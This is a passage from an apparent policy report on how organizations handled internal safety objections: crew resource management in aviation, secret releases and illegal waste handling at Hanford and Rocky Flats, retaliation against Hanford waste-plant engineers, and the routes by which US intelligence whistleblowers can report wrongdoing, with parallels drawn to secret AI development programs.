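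Accident records provide weaker evidence. GAO analyzed 169 accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 through 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management. In Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, the wind suddenly changed direction, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it. The plane crashed, killing 37 people. Such cases show that crews still failed to challenge captains more than a decade after crew resource management training began, but they do not show how many crashes the training prevented.

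In the transcripts that Noort and colleagues studied, listening improved after about 1981 while speaking up became less frequent. Juniors may have had less need to repeat themselves because captains responded the first time, or well-trained crews may have avoided accidents and so dropped out of the data. The changes appeared only among airlines from countries with low "power distance", where people are less willing to accept unequal power as normal. This is a rough measure, because the researchers knew each airline's home country but not each pilot's nationality. Still, the finding suggests that a course designed in the United States may work less well in a more deferential organization, and many military units are more deferential than an airline.

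### The case for hierarchy

Someone has to make the final decision, and a crew that debates every choice could run out of time. A captain is legally responsible for the aircraft and usually has more experience than the first officer. A clear chain of command also makes people less likely to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. In a NASA simulator study described by the NTSB, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying the plane themselves. This supports having a leader who can leave the hands-on work to others.

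The student pilots in the experiment with the A380 captain provide better evidence. Alone, they chose to land in 30% of the extremely risky situations, but when the captain wanted to abort, they insisted on landing in only 8%. Their deference made them follow a reckless captain, but it also let a cautious one restrain them. Juniors can be overconfident too, so a rule that always favored the person who objected would sometimes favor someone who was wrong.

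At airlines, if either pilot calls for the plane to abort a landing, the crew is supposed to do it, whatever the caller's rank. Aircraft carrier decks have a similar rule. The airline rule limits the harm from a bad decision to continue while keeping the captain in charge, and the crew can discuss who was right once the plane is safely climbing. But first officers call for an aborted landing less often than captains do, according to The Conversation. The article also cites a 2011 study in which pilots continued 95% of the unstable approaches they should have abandoned.

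Aborting a landing has its own drawbacks and dangers, so some of that reluctance is reasonable. The need to act quickly is a weaker reason to defer to superiors in a research program, where people usually have days or weeks to examine an objection before deploying an AI model.

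## Hanford and Rocky Flats: secrecy that hid releases and illegal waste handling

Outside investigators could examine an airliner or a space shuttle after a crash, but secrecy kept outsiders away from US nuclear weapons plants for decades. A worker there whose boss ignored a warning had almost nobody else to tell. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released a cloud of radioactive gas, and the people living downwind learned of it 36 years later. In the 1980s, the company that ran Rocky Flats, near Denver, stored toxic and radioactive waste illegally until the FBI raided the plant.

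### Plants that regulated themselves

Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, a single agency owned the weapons plants, set their production targets, guarded their secrets and wrote their safety rules. This was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from 1947 to the mid-1970s, and later the Department of Energy (DOE). Companies ran the plants under contract, including General Electric at Hanford in 1949 and Rockwell International at Rocky Flats from 1975 to 1989.

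Under its contract, Rockwell bore little of the financial risk of running the plant. According to the government's Supreme Court brief in *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States* (Clement, Keisler et al., 2006), DOE reimbursed Rockwell's allowable costs, paid it a base fee and added a bonus twice a year that depended partly on its environmental and safety record. But the grand jury that investigated the plant alleged that DOE had left environmental compliance off the list of bonus criteria. Rockwell could earn more by hiding environmental problems if they affected its bonus, or by ignoring them if they didn't.

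Self-regulation did reduce Hanford's releases. In the AEC's first years, its advisers declared that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up to investigate secret Cold War tests, reported that by 1949 Hanford had cut its daily releases of radioactive iodine to a thousandth of their wartime peak. But in December 1949 the AEC suspended its own precautions, which it could do without asking anyone outside the program.

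### The Green Run

Hanford made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors and then dissolving it in acid. Dissolving the fuel released gases, including iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production by detecting such gases, and it needed an American plant to practice on. On earlier flights, its instruments had lost track of Hanford's gases within two miles because the plant had become much cleaner. At a meeting on October 25, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to make a much dirtier release.

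On the night of December 2–3, staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. They called such fuel "green", which gave the test its name, the Green Run. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the fuel held about 600 times as much as it would have after 90 days (2^(74/8) ≈ 609). Staff also left off the plant's scrubbers, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine.

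Published figures for the release differ partly because some cover only iodine. The 1950 test report recorded about 7,800 curies of iodine-131 and 20,000 of xenon, a less hazardous gas. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) gives the combined total of almost 28,000 curies, while ACHRE rounded the iodine figure to 8,000. In 1992 the researcher Maurice Robkin recalculated the release as about 11,000 curies of iodine and 16,000 of xenon. His total is slightly lower but includes about 40% more iodine. The planners had expected only about 4,000 curies of iodine.

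They had also asked for weather that would keep the gas off the ground, but they didn't get it. The cloud hung over the area for several days before a storm carried it away. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's radiation safety divisions, told ACHRE that he had decided to proceed and did not recall any pressure from the Air Force. But GAO found that two of the contractor's officials disagreed about who had decided. One said the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable, while the other said the Air Force had gone ahead against the AEC's wishes.

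No regulation limited the size of such a release in 1949, and participants told GAO that they had considered it safe. But the Green Run exceeded Hanford's local limits for contamination of plants and animals. Readings reached 400 times the limit on vegetation and about 80 times the limit in animals' thyroids. Hanford had set these limits for permanent contamination, so a brief excess was less serious than it sounds. The worst-contaminated plants would still have taken about ten weeks to fall back to the limit through radioactive decay alone (8 × log₂ 400 ≈ 69 days).

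Scientists did not yet know that people, especially children, take in most of their iodine-131 by drinking milk from cows that grazed on contaminated grass, so the planners were lucky that the harm was not greater. ACHRE judged the likely health effects too slight to distinguish from disease with other causes. Hanford's routine releases from 1944 to 1947, also secret, came to about 685,000 curies of iodine, more than 80 times as much as this release.

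One objection survives in the classified record. Herbert Parker, a Hanford manager, wrote in his monthly report that the risk to personnel had been "negligible", but that contamination had come close enough to significant levels for the radiation safety staff to resist a repeat. Secrecy did not stop him from recording his doubts candidly, but he did so after the release, and nobody who read the report was likely to tell the families downwind.

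### What Hanford needed to hide

ACHRE distinguished between keeping the risk of a release secret and keeping its purpose or methods secret. The Air Force had a good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, because Soviet engineers who learned of it might have found ways to hide their own gases. Hiding the risk is much harder to justify. The government announced many bomb tests in advance while keeping the bombs' designs secret. If Hanford's neighbors had received a similar warning, they could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate.

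A warning might have made Soviet agents curious about the release, and ACHRE said it was not equipped to judge whether that risk was reason enough not to give one. But the test seems to have had only modest value, since ACHRE found no reference to it in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence.

In other cases, officials mixed security concerns with fear of embarrassment. In 1946, security agents took a Hanford biologist, disguised as a Department of Agriculture expert, to local farms so that he could secretly measure the iodine in animals' thyroids. According to an internal memo at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wanted health reports classified separately. The memo's author believed Oppenheimer was trying to protect the project from lawsuits.

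In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Managers worried about the public reaction and also feared that outsiders could use contamination figures to estimate the site's plutonium output. They published no figures or warnings about the fish for many years. Because they had a real security reason as well as a selfish one, an employee who wanted to warn people could not simply have called the secrecy improper. Someone would have had to weigh the health of the people eating the fish against the value of the secret, and no independent body had that job.

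In February 1986, DOE released 19,000 pages about Hanford's early operations in response to activists' requests. Reporters and residents found references to the Green Run in them, as ACHRE recounts. After requests and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act, officials declassified most of the 1950 report on the test in 1989. Senator John Glenn asked GAO to look for similar tests, and it found 12 more. Further searches by DOE and the Defense Department brought the number of known secret releases to several hundred.

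By then, many residents no longer believed the government. Tom Bailie, who grew up on a farm near Hanford, told ACHRE about a "death mile" where he said every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. His account does not prove that Hanford caused these illnesses. ACHRE doubted that even a well-conducted federally funded study could now reassure people like him.

### Did waste law apply to a bomb factory?

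Rocky Flats made the plutonium triggers for nuclear bombs, and about 40,000 people worked there between 1952 and 1989, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Then June 6 1989* (2014). In November 1980 the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) took effect. It required a permit to store, treat or dispose of hazardous waste, either from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from an authorized state. DOE claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) described in its report how DOE retreated from this position:

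| Period | Waste that DOE said was exempt | What ended the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | All hazardous waste at weapons plants | A federal court ruling about a plant in Tennessee |
| 1984–87 | Hazardous waste mixed with radioactive material | A partial agreement with regulators in 1986 and DOE's own rule in 1987 |
| 1987–90 | Mixed waste that DOE said it was keeping in order to recover plutonium | A federal court ruling about Rocky Flats |

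DOE's position had some legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the Clean Water Act did not cover radioactive material regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. Because of that ruling, a prosecutor told the jurors they could not indict anyone for releasing such material into rivers. But DOE never asked the president for an exemption from RCRA, which it could have done if it believed that obeying the law would endanger national security. An exemption would have let the plant keep operating legally, but a president would have had to take responsibility for the decision.

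According to the jurors, between 1985 and the 1989 raid DOE denied almost all requests by EPA and Colorado's health department to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction. DOE also did little checking of its own. Of its roughly 55 employees at the plant in 1985, only two worked on environmental and safety issues, both part-time. Rockwell drafted letters to regulators for DOE to send as its own, as well as the reports DOE used to decide Rockwell's bonus.

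The jurors heard from no defense lawyers, and Sherman Finesilver, the judge who had sworn them in, later found that their evidence didn't adequately support their report. The prosecutors also criticized the report, but they agreed with its basic complaint about DOE. In a sentencing memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*, they described DOE's "general disdain for and hostility to outside regulation".

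The plant contained real secrets, such as how workers shaped the plutonium, and an inspector might have seen some of them. DOE could have addressed this by giving a few inspectors security clearances. Once EPA got in, it told DOE and Rockwell in early 1989 that they were illegally storing wastes, many of them only slightly radioactive. The details of that violation would have been of little use to a foreign bomb designer.

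### Concrete that stayed soft

To empty one of its waste ponds, Rockwell mixed the sludge with cement and poured it into plastic-lined cardboard boxes. It expected the mixture, called pondcrete, to harden into blocks weighing 1,500 to 1,800 pounds, and expected to bury them at the Nevada Test Site within six months. In 1987 the Nevada site learned that pondcrete contained chemicals banned from land disposal, and Rockwell stopped the shipments. Thousands of blocks of pondcrete and a similar product, saltcrete, then piled up outdoors under tarps. Many had the texture of mush or modeling clay. Boxes collapsed or split, and wind and rain carried waste off the storage pads.

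A chemical operator told the grand jury that he had regularly warned his foreman about leaking pondcrete blocks, and that the foreman had told him to "cap" the soft ones with concrete to fool inspectors. John Krupar, a DOE inspector, testified that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager put up a fence to keep him away from the pondcrete. Another operator, Jackie Brever, said managers threatened her after she began talking to the FBI about waste burning.

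Some of the bad news did reach DOE. According to Special Grand Jury 89-2, Rockwell told DOE's managers about the first pondcrete spill in May 1988, but the managers did nothing until April 1989. DOE also refused Rockwell's request for money to shelter the boxes. DOE was therefore an obstacle too, because it knew about the danger and would not pay to reduce it.

Rockwell's managers overruled their own staff about wastewater too. The company sprayed an average of 68 million gallons of treated sewage a year on 17 acres, enough to cover the land about 12 feet deep. The manager in charge recommended stopping when the ground was frozen, but senior managers told staff to continue. In February 1989 chromic acid leaked into the sewage plant, and Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto frozen ground. A DOE employee asked the company to stop until someone had identified the liquid, but Rockwell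 kept spraying. The jurors concluded that Rockwell wanted to avoid the bad publicity of sending colored water directly into a town's reservoir.

Before pondcrete production began, James Stone, a Rockwell engineer, predicted that the material would fail. He wrote on an engineering order for the process, "This design will not work in my opinion." A court later found that Rockwell had instructed him not to tell DOE about environmental, health and safety problems. After his job ended in 1986, he took his information to the FBI. In 1989 he sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered.

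The government joined Stone's suit and won about $4.17 million, three times the damages the jury had found. Stone had blamed the system's piping, but the case at trial was that a new foreman had reduced the amount of cement, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Tightens Rules Regarding Whistleblowers Who Qualify as Original Sources*. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Stone was not an original source of the information behind the winning claim. The government kept its judgment and Stone lost his part of it, according to Judge Briscoe's (2007) *Order on Remand from the United States Supreme Court*.

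The rule that defeated Stone is meant to stop people from profiting by repeating public information. It also penalizes someone who correctly predicts a failure but gets the cause wrong, which is likely with early warnings about new technology.

### The raid and the plea

The FBI began investigating Rocky Flats in 1987. According to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, a DOE memo containing the phrase "how really bad the site is" helped trigger the investigation after a congressional hearing made it public that year. The agents found much of what they needed in the files of Colorado's health department. The jurors alleged that the department had known about violations since 1985 and had not pursued criminal charges.

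According to Colorado Newsline, FBI agent Jon Lipsky arrived at Rocky Flats on June 6, 1989, for what the plant's staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. About 75 FBI and EPA investigators then searched the site, the first time two federal agencies had raided another. DOE suspended nuclear operations at the plant after the raid and closed it permanently in 1992. By then, the end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for new warheads.

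A grand jury of 23 Coloradans heard 110 witnesses over more than two years. By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict Rockwell, its successor EG&G, and eight managers, five from Rockwell and three from DOE. But the prosecutors had already been negotiating with Rockwell for nine months, and Mike Norton, the US attorney for Colorado, refused to sign the indictments. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors, including illegally storing pondcrete, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The government charged no individuals.

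A House subcommittee led by Howard Wolpe said the prosecutors had "bargained away the truth". The prosecutors replied that they had won the largest hazardous-waste fine in history and, for the first time, had prevented taxpayers from paying a DOE contractor's fine. Hassler (1994), a lawyer who had worked on the case in 1990 and 1991, defended them in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, noting that no earlier fine at a DOE plant had exceeded about $100,000.

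Wolpe's subcommittee had also claimed that Justice Department lawyers in Washington wanted a low fine while Denver's prosecutors wanted a high one. Hassler found that the subcommittee had mistaken a Denver prosecutor for a Washington lawyer. One Denver prosecutor favored $20 million and the other $1 million, while the Washington lawyers wanted $4 million to $6 million. Hassler was defending former colleagues, but his correction seriously weakens the claim that Washington undercut the case.

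The most frightening allegation remains unproven. Investigators suspected that Rockwell had secretly burned radioactive waste at night after DOE ordered an incinerator shut down. The prosecutors concluded that it had not, but Lipsky disagreed. Calhoun notes in *Wake-up Call* that Rockwell demanded a statement clearing the incinerator before it would settle. A statement obtained that way is weak evidence, but Hassler reported that the lead prosecutor and EPA's lead agent both disagreed with Lipsky. The illegal use of the incinerator before the shutdown is better established. The prosecutors accepted that the plant had treated hazardous waste in it, but brought no charges because DOE had endorsed the practice.

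Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, argued that DOE staff had acted within a culture that neither Congress nor regulators had challenged. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked the subcommittee. Wolpe answered that a culture is only a group of individuals, and that the law exists to change behavior. Fimberg's argument is reasonable for the storage of mixed waste, because nobody in the country had a permit to store it permanently and the plant could not operate without producing more. It is much weaker for false statements, and even Fimberg thought there might have been grounds to charge some people with making them.

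Fimberg wanted to help the jurors write a report, but his superiors argued that the law allowed such reports only on organized crime. The jurors wrote their own, and Judge Finesilver sealed it. Grand jury secrecy protects people who may never face charges, but here it also kept the public from reading a critique of a government agency. In September 1992 the newspaper Westword published leaked excerpts. The judge released an edited version four months later, and it contained no evidence of secret night burning. Even the subcommittee's chief lawyer thought the original was not fit to publish, because the jurors had not supported all their claims with evidence.

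### Who got past the secrecy

At Hanford, activists and reporters learned a great deal from documents they obtained and exposed the Green Run, but far too late for anyone to avoid the gas. At Rocky Flats, outsiders had evidence much earlier. After a fire in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil at more than 200 times the normal level for Colorado, according to Westword's *Bombs Away*. Protests and lawsuits followed, but the plant operated for another 20 years. The courts gradually rejected DOE's claims to be exempt from waste law, but their rulings did not uncover the leaking boxes.

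The raid was more effective because the FBI could get a search warrant and did not have to rely on DOE's cooperation. The FBI also needed someone who knew the plant well and could explain where to look, and it used Stone's information in its affidavit for the warrant. He had left Rockwell by then, so he was no longer risking his job there.

A secret AI program would probably be harder to expose. Plutonium and iodine traveled beyond the fences, where outsiders could measure them, but evidence that a model failed a safety test might exist only on a secure computer. If nobody inside reported it, an outside agency might have no reason to seek a warrant.

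Those who helped expose Rocky Flats also faced consequences. The Justice Department investigated the jurors over the leak and decided in 1993 to take no action. Lipsky testified to Congress in 1992, and the FBI moved him to Los Angeles in January 1993. He said the transfer was a punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent*.

The raid made Rockwell take internal warnings more seriously. In the fall of 1989, its director of environmental affairs told the company's chairman that operating Rocky Flats in any way would expose Rockwell to criminal prosecution, and the company decided to give up the contract. Managers had heard for years that the plant was breaking the law, but now a grand jury was investigating them.

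## The Hanford waste treatment plant: engineers who objected and were removed

After Hanford stopped making plutonium, DOE had to clean up the waste, and it again hired private companies to do the work. Most of this work is not classified, so an engineer who thinks it is unsafe can talk to reporters, sue an employer or write to an outside safety agency without breaking a secrecy law. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer on the site's new waste treatment plant, eventually did all three. In July 2010 he gave managers a list of 50 concerns about the plant, and his employer removed him from the project the next day. Donna Busche, a safety manager on the same project, lost her job in 2014.

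### Keeping the waste moving

Hanford's underground tanks hold more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste, and by some estimates another million gallons have leaked into the ground, according to the appeals court opinion in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014). The plant is meant to melt the waste with glass-forming materials and pour the mixture into steel containers. The glass should stay stable for the hundreds of years it takes the waste to lose its radioactivity. The Department of Energy (DOE) hired Bechtel National to design and build the plant, and Bechtel hired URS for part of the work.

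The plant's designers wanted to separate the most dangerous waste from the rest before melting it, in a building called the Pretreatment Facility. The waste contains solids that sink unless something keeps stirring the liquid. They chose pulse jet mixers, which suck liquid into a tube and squirt it out again. These have no moving parts inside the tank to break, which matters because some of the plant's equipment must run for 40 years without maintenance.

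If the mixers are too weak, two kinds of accident become more likely. Radiation splits water and releases hydrogen, and a thick layer of sludge can trap the gas until a large amount escapes at once and catches fire or explodes. Plutonium particles are also heavy enough to settle, and if enough of them collected at the bottom of a tank, they could start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. This would release a burst of intense radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb.

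### The fifty-point list

Tamosaitis, a URS engineer, led a study of 28 technical problems at the plant. The project had declared 27 of them resolved by October 2009, leaving only the mixing problem. According to his lawsuit, he wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel risked losing a $6 million fee if it missed a June deadline. Bechtel announced the problem was closed. The fee was about 0.05% of the plant's cost, which ENR, a construction magazine, put at $12.3 billion in 2014.

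Tamosaitis took his list to a project meeting on July 1. He also emailed several of the plant's consultants, hoping they would oppose the closure and publicize his concerns. That day Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, forwarded Bill Gay, a URS manager, a DOE message about the emails. In it, DOE invited Bechtel to use the message "to accelerate staffing changes". Russo added, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Gay replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day.

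On July 2 a URS manager told Tamosaitis to hand over his badge and phone and leave the site. Tamosaitis had supervised a $500 million program with 15 to 50 staff. URS kept him on the payroll but moved him to a basement office with nobody to supervise.

Bechtel and URS said he had finished his work and sent inappropriate emails, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. Their account is partly plausible, because the project had officially closed the last item in his study, and many managers would object to an employee recruiting consultants to oppose a decision. But the messages the court quoted show anger about his emails and do not mention a finished assignment.

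The Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers from punishing employees who raise nuclear safety concerns. An employee must first complain to the Labor Department and can sue if the department has not ruled within a year. Tamosaitis complained in July 2010 and sued in November 2011. KSL's *Court reinstates whistleblower case at nuke site* reports that a judge dismissed the case in 2012, partly because URS had acted on Bechtel's instructions.

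The appeals court revived the case against URS in 2014, holding that a company cannot excuse reprisal by saying a customer demanded it. Gay had conceded that if Bechtel told him to transfer a woman because of her sex, he would protest to his headquarters. A jury could infer from this that URS had been free to refuse Bechtel's demand about Tamosaitis. But the court was deciding only whether Tamosaitis should get a trial, so it had to read the evidence in his favor. URS continued to deny any reprisal. The claim against DOE failed because Tamosaitis had added the department to his Labor Department complaint too late.

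URS had meanwhile dismissed Tamosaitis in October 2013, after 44 years of employment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Whistle-blower fired from Hanford nuclear site*. In August 2015 AECOM, which had bought URS, settled his case for $4.1 million before it reached a jury. The law helped him get compensation, but five years too late to affect the decision he had objected to.

### A board that can only recommend

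Two weeks after his removal, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created this independent agency in 1988 to oversee safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites, which civilian nuclear regulators did not cover. The Board has five seats, and the president appoints its members with Senate confirmation. It can inspect sites, take sworn testimony and send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, but it cannot order DOE to act. DOE must respond publicly to a recommendation but can reject it, as it did with one about tritium facilities in South Carolina.

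The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages for *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011). It found that managers at both DOE and the contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially when it affected the schedule or budget. Staff firmly believed that anyone who kept arguing could lose their place on the project, and many saw Tamosaitis in his basement cubicle as a warning. The Board did not rule on whether he had suffered reprisal.

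DOE's own reviewers had called the project's formal procedures for handling objections generally effective and had reported that most employees did not fear reprisal. The Board found that staff seldom used the procedures and that some did not trust them. It also learned that managers had escorted employees to their interviews with DOE's reviewers, which gave the employees good reason not to voice concerns. One safety expert testified that colleagues avoided DOE's employee concerns office because they expected it to "bury issues".

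DOE's managers also reacted badly to public dissent. After a safety expert declined at a public hearing in October 2010 to defend DOE's figure for how fast radioactive dust settles out of the air, a top DOE manager rebuked the expert. DOE used the figure, 1 centimeter per second, to estimate how much dust from an accident would reach people outside Hanford. A Bechtel study in July 2009 had found that the right figure for Hanford was 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second. More dust reaches the public when it settles more slowly, so DOE's figure made accidents look less harmful. Two senior DOE officials testified that nobody had shown them the study, although another witness said DOE knew about it.

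The Board found that project staff already knew about the technical problems on Tamosaitis's list and were tracking them. He objected when managers declared a known danger solved. A confidential tip line would have added little, because the managers already had the information.

A similar board might be able to investigate a secret AI program. The board that investigated Hanford also oversees classified weapons work, and it published its findings while keeping the record of the investigation private.

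DOE accepted the recommendation in June 2011 and sent the Board a plan that December (Department of Energy, 2011). DOE was still carrying out the plan when URS dismissed Tamosaitis and then Busche.

### The safety manager

Busche was the plant's manager of environmental and nuclear safety. Construction could not go ahead without her approval on safety, the public radio station KNKX reported, so she had more formal power than Tamosaitis. She filed two complaints with the Labor Department and sued the contractors, alleging that they harassed her and saw her as a "roadblock" to meeting deadlines.

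On February 18, 2014, URS fired her, citing "unprofessional conduct". She said her manager had been signing inaccurate documents that were not ready for release. URS denied that the firing was punitive or connected to her criticism, according to SEJ's *Official Who Raised Safety Concerns at Hanford Nuclear Site Is Fired*. URS gave few details of the alleged misconduct, so outsiders had little evidence to judge its account.

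The energy secretary's office asked DOE's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to investigate. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014) reports that Bechtel withheld 235 documents and URS withheld 4,305. URS later agreed to release some of the documents it had called irrelevant. Both companies' contracts required them to give government auditors even confidential communications with lawyers. The companies replied that this requirement was unenforceable when a lawsuit was likely, and that they could lose their legal privilege in court if they shared the documents. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion.

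The companies' legal worry was understandable, since Busche was already suing them. But most serious reprisal cases are likely to end in a lawsuit, so accepting their argument would block an inspector general in the cases where one is most needed. In a secret AI program run by a contractor, an investigator with every necessary clearance could face the same refusal.

### Were the engineers right?

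Tamosaitis was right that the project had not solved the mixing problem by June 2010. DOE halted construction of the Pretreatment Facility in 2012 because of unresolved technical questions, including mixing. In 2015 his lawyer, Jack Sheridan, told ExchangeMonitor that the problem was still unsolved and that the tests Tamosaitis had wanted were finally under way. Sheridan was arguing for a client, but DOE would have had little reason to stop work on an expensive building over a problem Bechtel had already fixed.

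Later evidence also supported the fear of a chain reaction. The plant's safety analysis assumed that plutonium oxide particles were at most 10 microns (a hundredth of a millimeter) across. Size matters because a small particle twice as wide sinks about four times as fast. In August 2010 the project received a report that the 10-micron assumption was not cautious enough, but nobody acted on it until February 2011, when the project concluded that it might no longer be able to dismiss a chain reaction as incredible. The company that ran Hanford's tanks then stopped work on the affected ones.

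The evidence supports the claim that Bechtel closed the question about the mixers too early, but it does not prove that the original design would have caused an accident. Further tests might have shown that the mixers were good enough, and the engineers could still have been right to ask for them.

In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay $125 million to settle government claims that, among other things, they had charged for substandard materials and work at the plant. The companies did not admit liability. Tamosaitis and Busche were two of the three people who had brought the original suit.

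The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, judging that DOE had adequately addressed the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019). In October 2025 the plant began turning some of Hanford's less radioactive waste into glass, using a process that bypasses the unfinished Pretreatment Facility.

### What auditors found elsewhere

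Other DOE sites had these problems too. GAO auditors read 87 whistleblower case files and interviewed officials at ten of the department's largest sites for *Department of Energy* (2016). They found that DOE had issued only two violation notices for reprisal in 20 years. In 2013, DOE had decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its own policy on nuclear safety reprisals. One contractor had fired an employee, allegedly because she cooperated with GAO.

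DOE let many contractors measure how free their own employees felt to speak up. Some of their surveys had response rates of about 5%, and contractor officials told GAO that some employees doubted the surveys were anonymous. If the most frightened employees are the least likely to answer, the surveys will make a workplace look more open than it is. Independent reviews used sounder methods and did find problems.

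Employees who asked DOE to remedy a reprisal had to file motions and argue before an administrative judge, which was difficult without a lawyer. DOE dismissed one complaint as too vague. When the employee supplied more detail on appeal, DOE treated it as a new version of events and rejected the appeal.

DOE has since fixed several of these faults. In January 2017 it changed its rules to let it fine contractors for reprisals involving nuclear safety, and its enforcement office now has to check Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter. According to FEDweek, DOE also told its contracting staff that the government does not necessarily have to pay a company's legal costs in a whistleblower case, even if the company wins.

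GAO counts four of its six recommendations as implemented. DOE has only partly carried out the recommendation to measure, routinely and independently, whether contractor employees feel free to speak up. Without that measure, DOE will struggle to show that employees trust its improved rules.

### One member left

The Board has weakened badly since its Hanford investigation. It lost its quorum in early 2025, and since that October it has had only one member, Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Malone reported in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the Board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January 2026 unless the empty seats were filled. Lee was still the only member in July.

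By law, DOE must give the Board prompt and unfettered access to the information it needs. Lee (2026) told Congress in January that DOE had not formally refused any request but was late with several responses. One overdue response was a report on Hanford equipment meant to prevent an explosion of radioactive waste after an earthquake. By July, Lee reported eight explicit refusals and the most significant access problems in the Board's history. The Board's staff had been unable to review the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas.

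None of the eight refusals concerned Hanford. DOE's weapons agency said that some of the meetings and documents were internal, dealt with decisions not yet made, or covered facilities outside the Board's remit. The last reason may be fair in some cases, but the Board's staff need to see plans before officials settle them to catch problems while they are still cheap to fix. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute continued into late November.

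DOE also loosened its internal rules in August 2026, revising 46 operating directives and cancelling four others. It said it wanted to hold contractors accountable for performance instead of procedure. In a November letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate the changes, which they feared would weaken safety protections, give contractors more discretion and eliminate formal ways of resolving disputes.

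## How a person with a clearance may lawfully report wrongdoing

Walter Tamosaitis could take his objections outside the Hanford project, but an employee with classified evidence can lawfully take it to far fewer people. US law lists officials who may receive such evidence and gives some of them deadlines for responding. Agencies may not punish an employee who follows the procedure, but Congress added that protection years after it created the procedure.

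### A route first, then protection

Most of these rules concern the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that handle intelligence for the US government. Congress left their staff out of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most other federal employees. In 1998 it passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, which let intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress through their agency's inspector general. Despite its name, the act did not protect anyone from punishment. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, traces what Congress and President Obama added later:

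| Year | Measure | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2010 | An inspector general for the whole intelligence community, and a general ban on reprisal for complaints to that office |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | A ban on reprisals that affect jobs or clearances, with reviews inside the government |
| 2014 | Intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2014 | The directive's protections in statute, now also covering disclosures to the congressional intelligence committees |
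| 2018 | Amendment to a surveillance law | Similar protection for intelligence contractors |
| 2022 | Intelligence authorization acts for fiscal 2022 and 2023 | Sole authority for inspectors general to decide what is an urgent concern, which no longer had to involve classified information |

The protections cover more than urgent concerns. An employee makes a protected disclosure by reporting a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law or rule, mismanaged a program, grossly wasted money, abused authority or created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee can report this to a supervisor, the agency head, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence or the intelligence committees. The disclosure is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

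### One complaint, day by day

An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. It can also be a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. For example, if a manager at an intelligence agency tells Congress that an AI model passed its safety tests, and a researcher knows that it failed one, the manager's false statement clearly qualifies.

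The researcher files a complaint with the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The committees may receive it 21 days after the researcher filed it. None of these steps pauses the program, so the agency could start using the model before the committees learn of the failed test.

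If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the researcher may go to the committees directly. But the researcher must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and then follow the head's guidance on protecting classified information. The agency head, whose program is under criticism, therefore gets advance warning, sets the security rules for the meeting, and could delay the complaint by being slow to give the guidance.

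An agency head who has a conflict of interest is supposed to return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it through the Director of National Intelligence or, for the Pentagon's four intelligence agencies, the secretary of defense. But the agency head decides whether there is a conflict.

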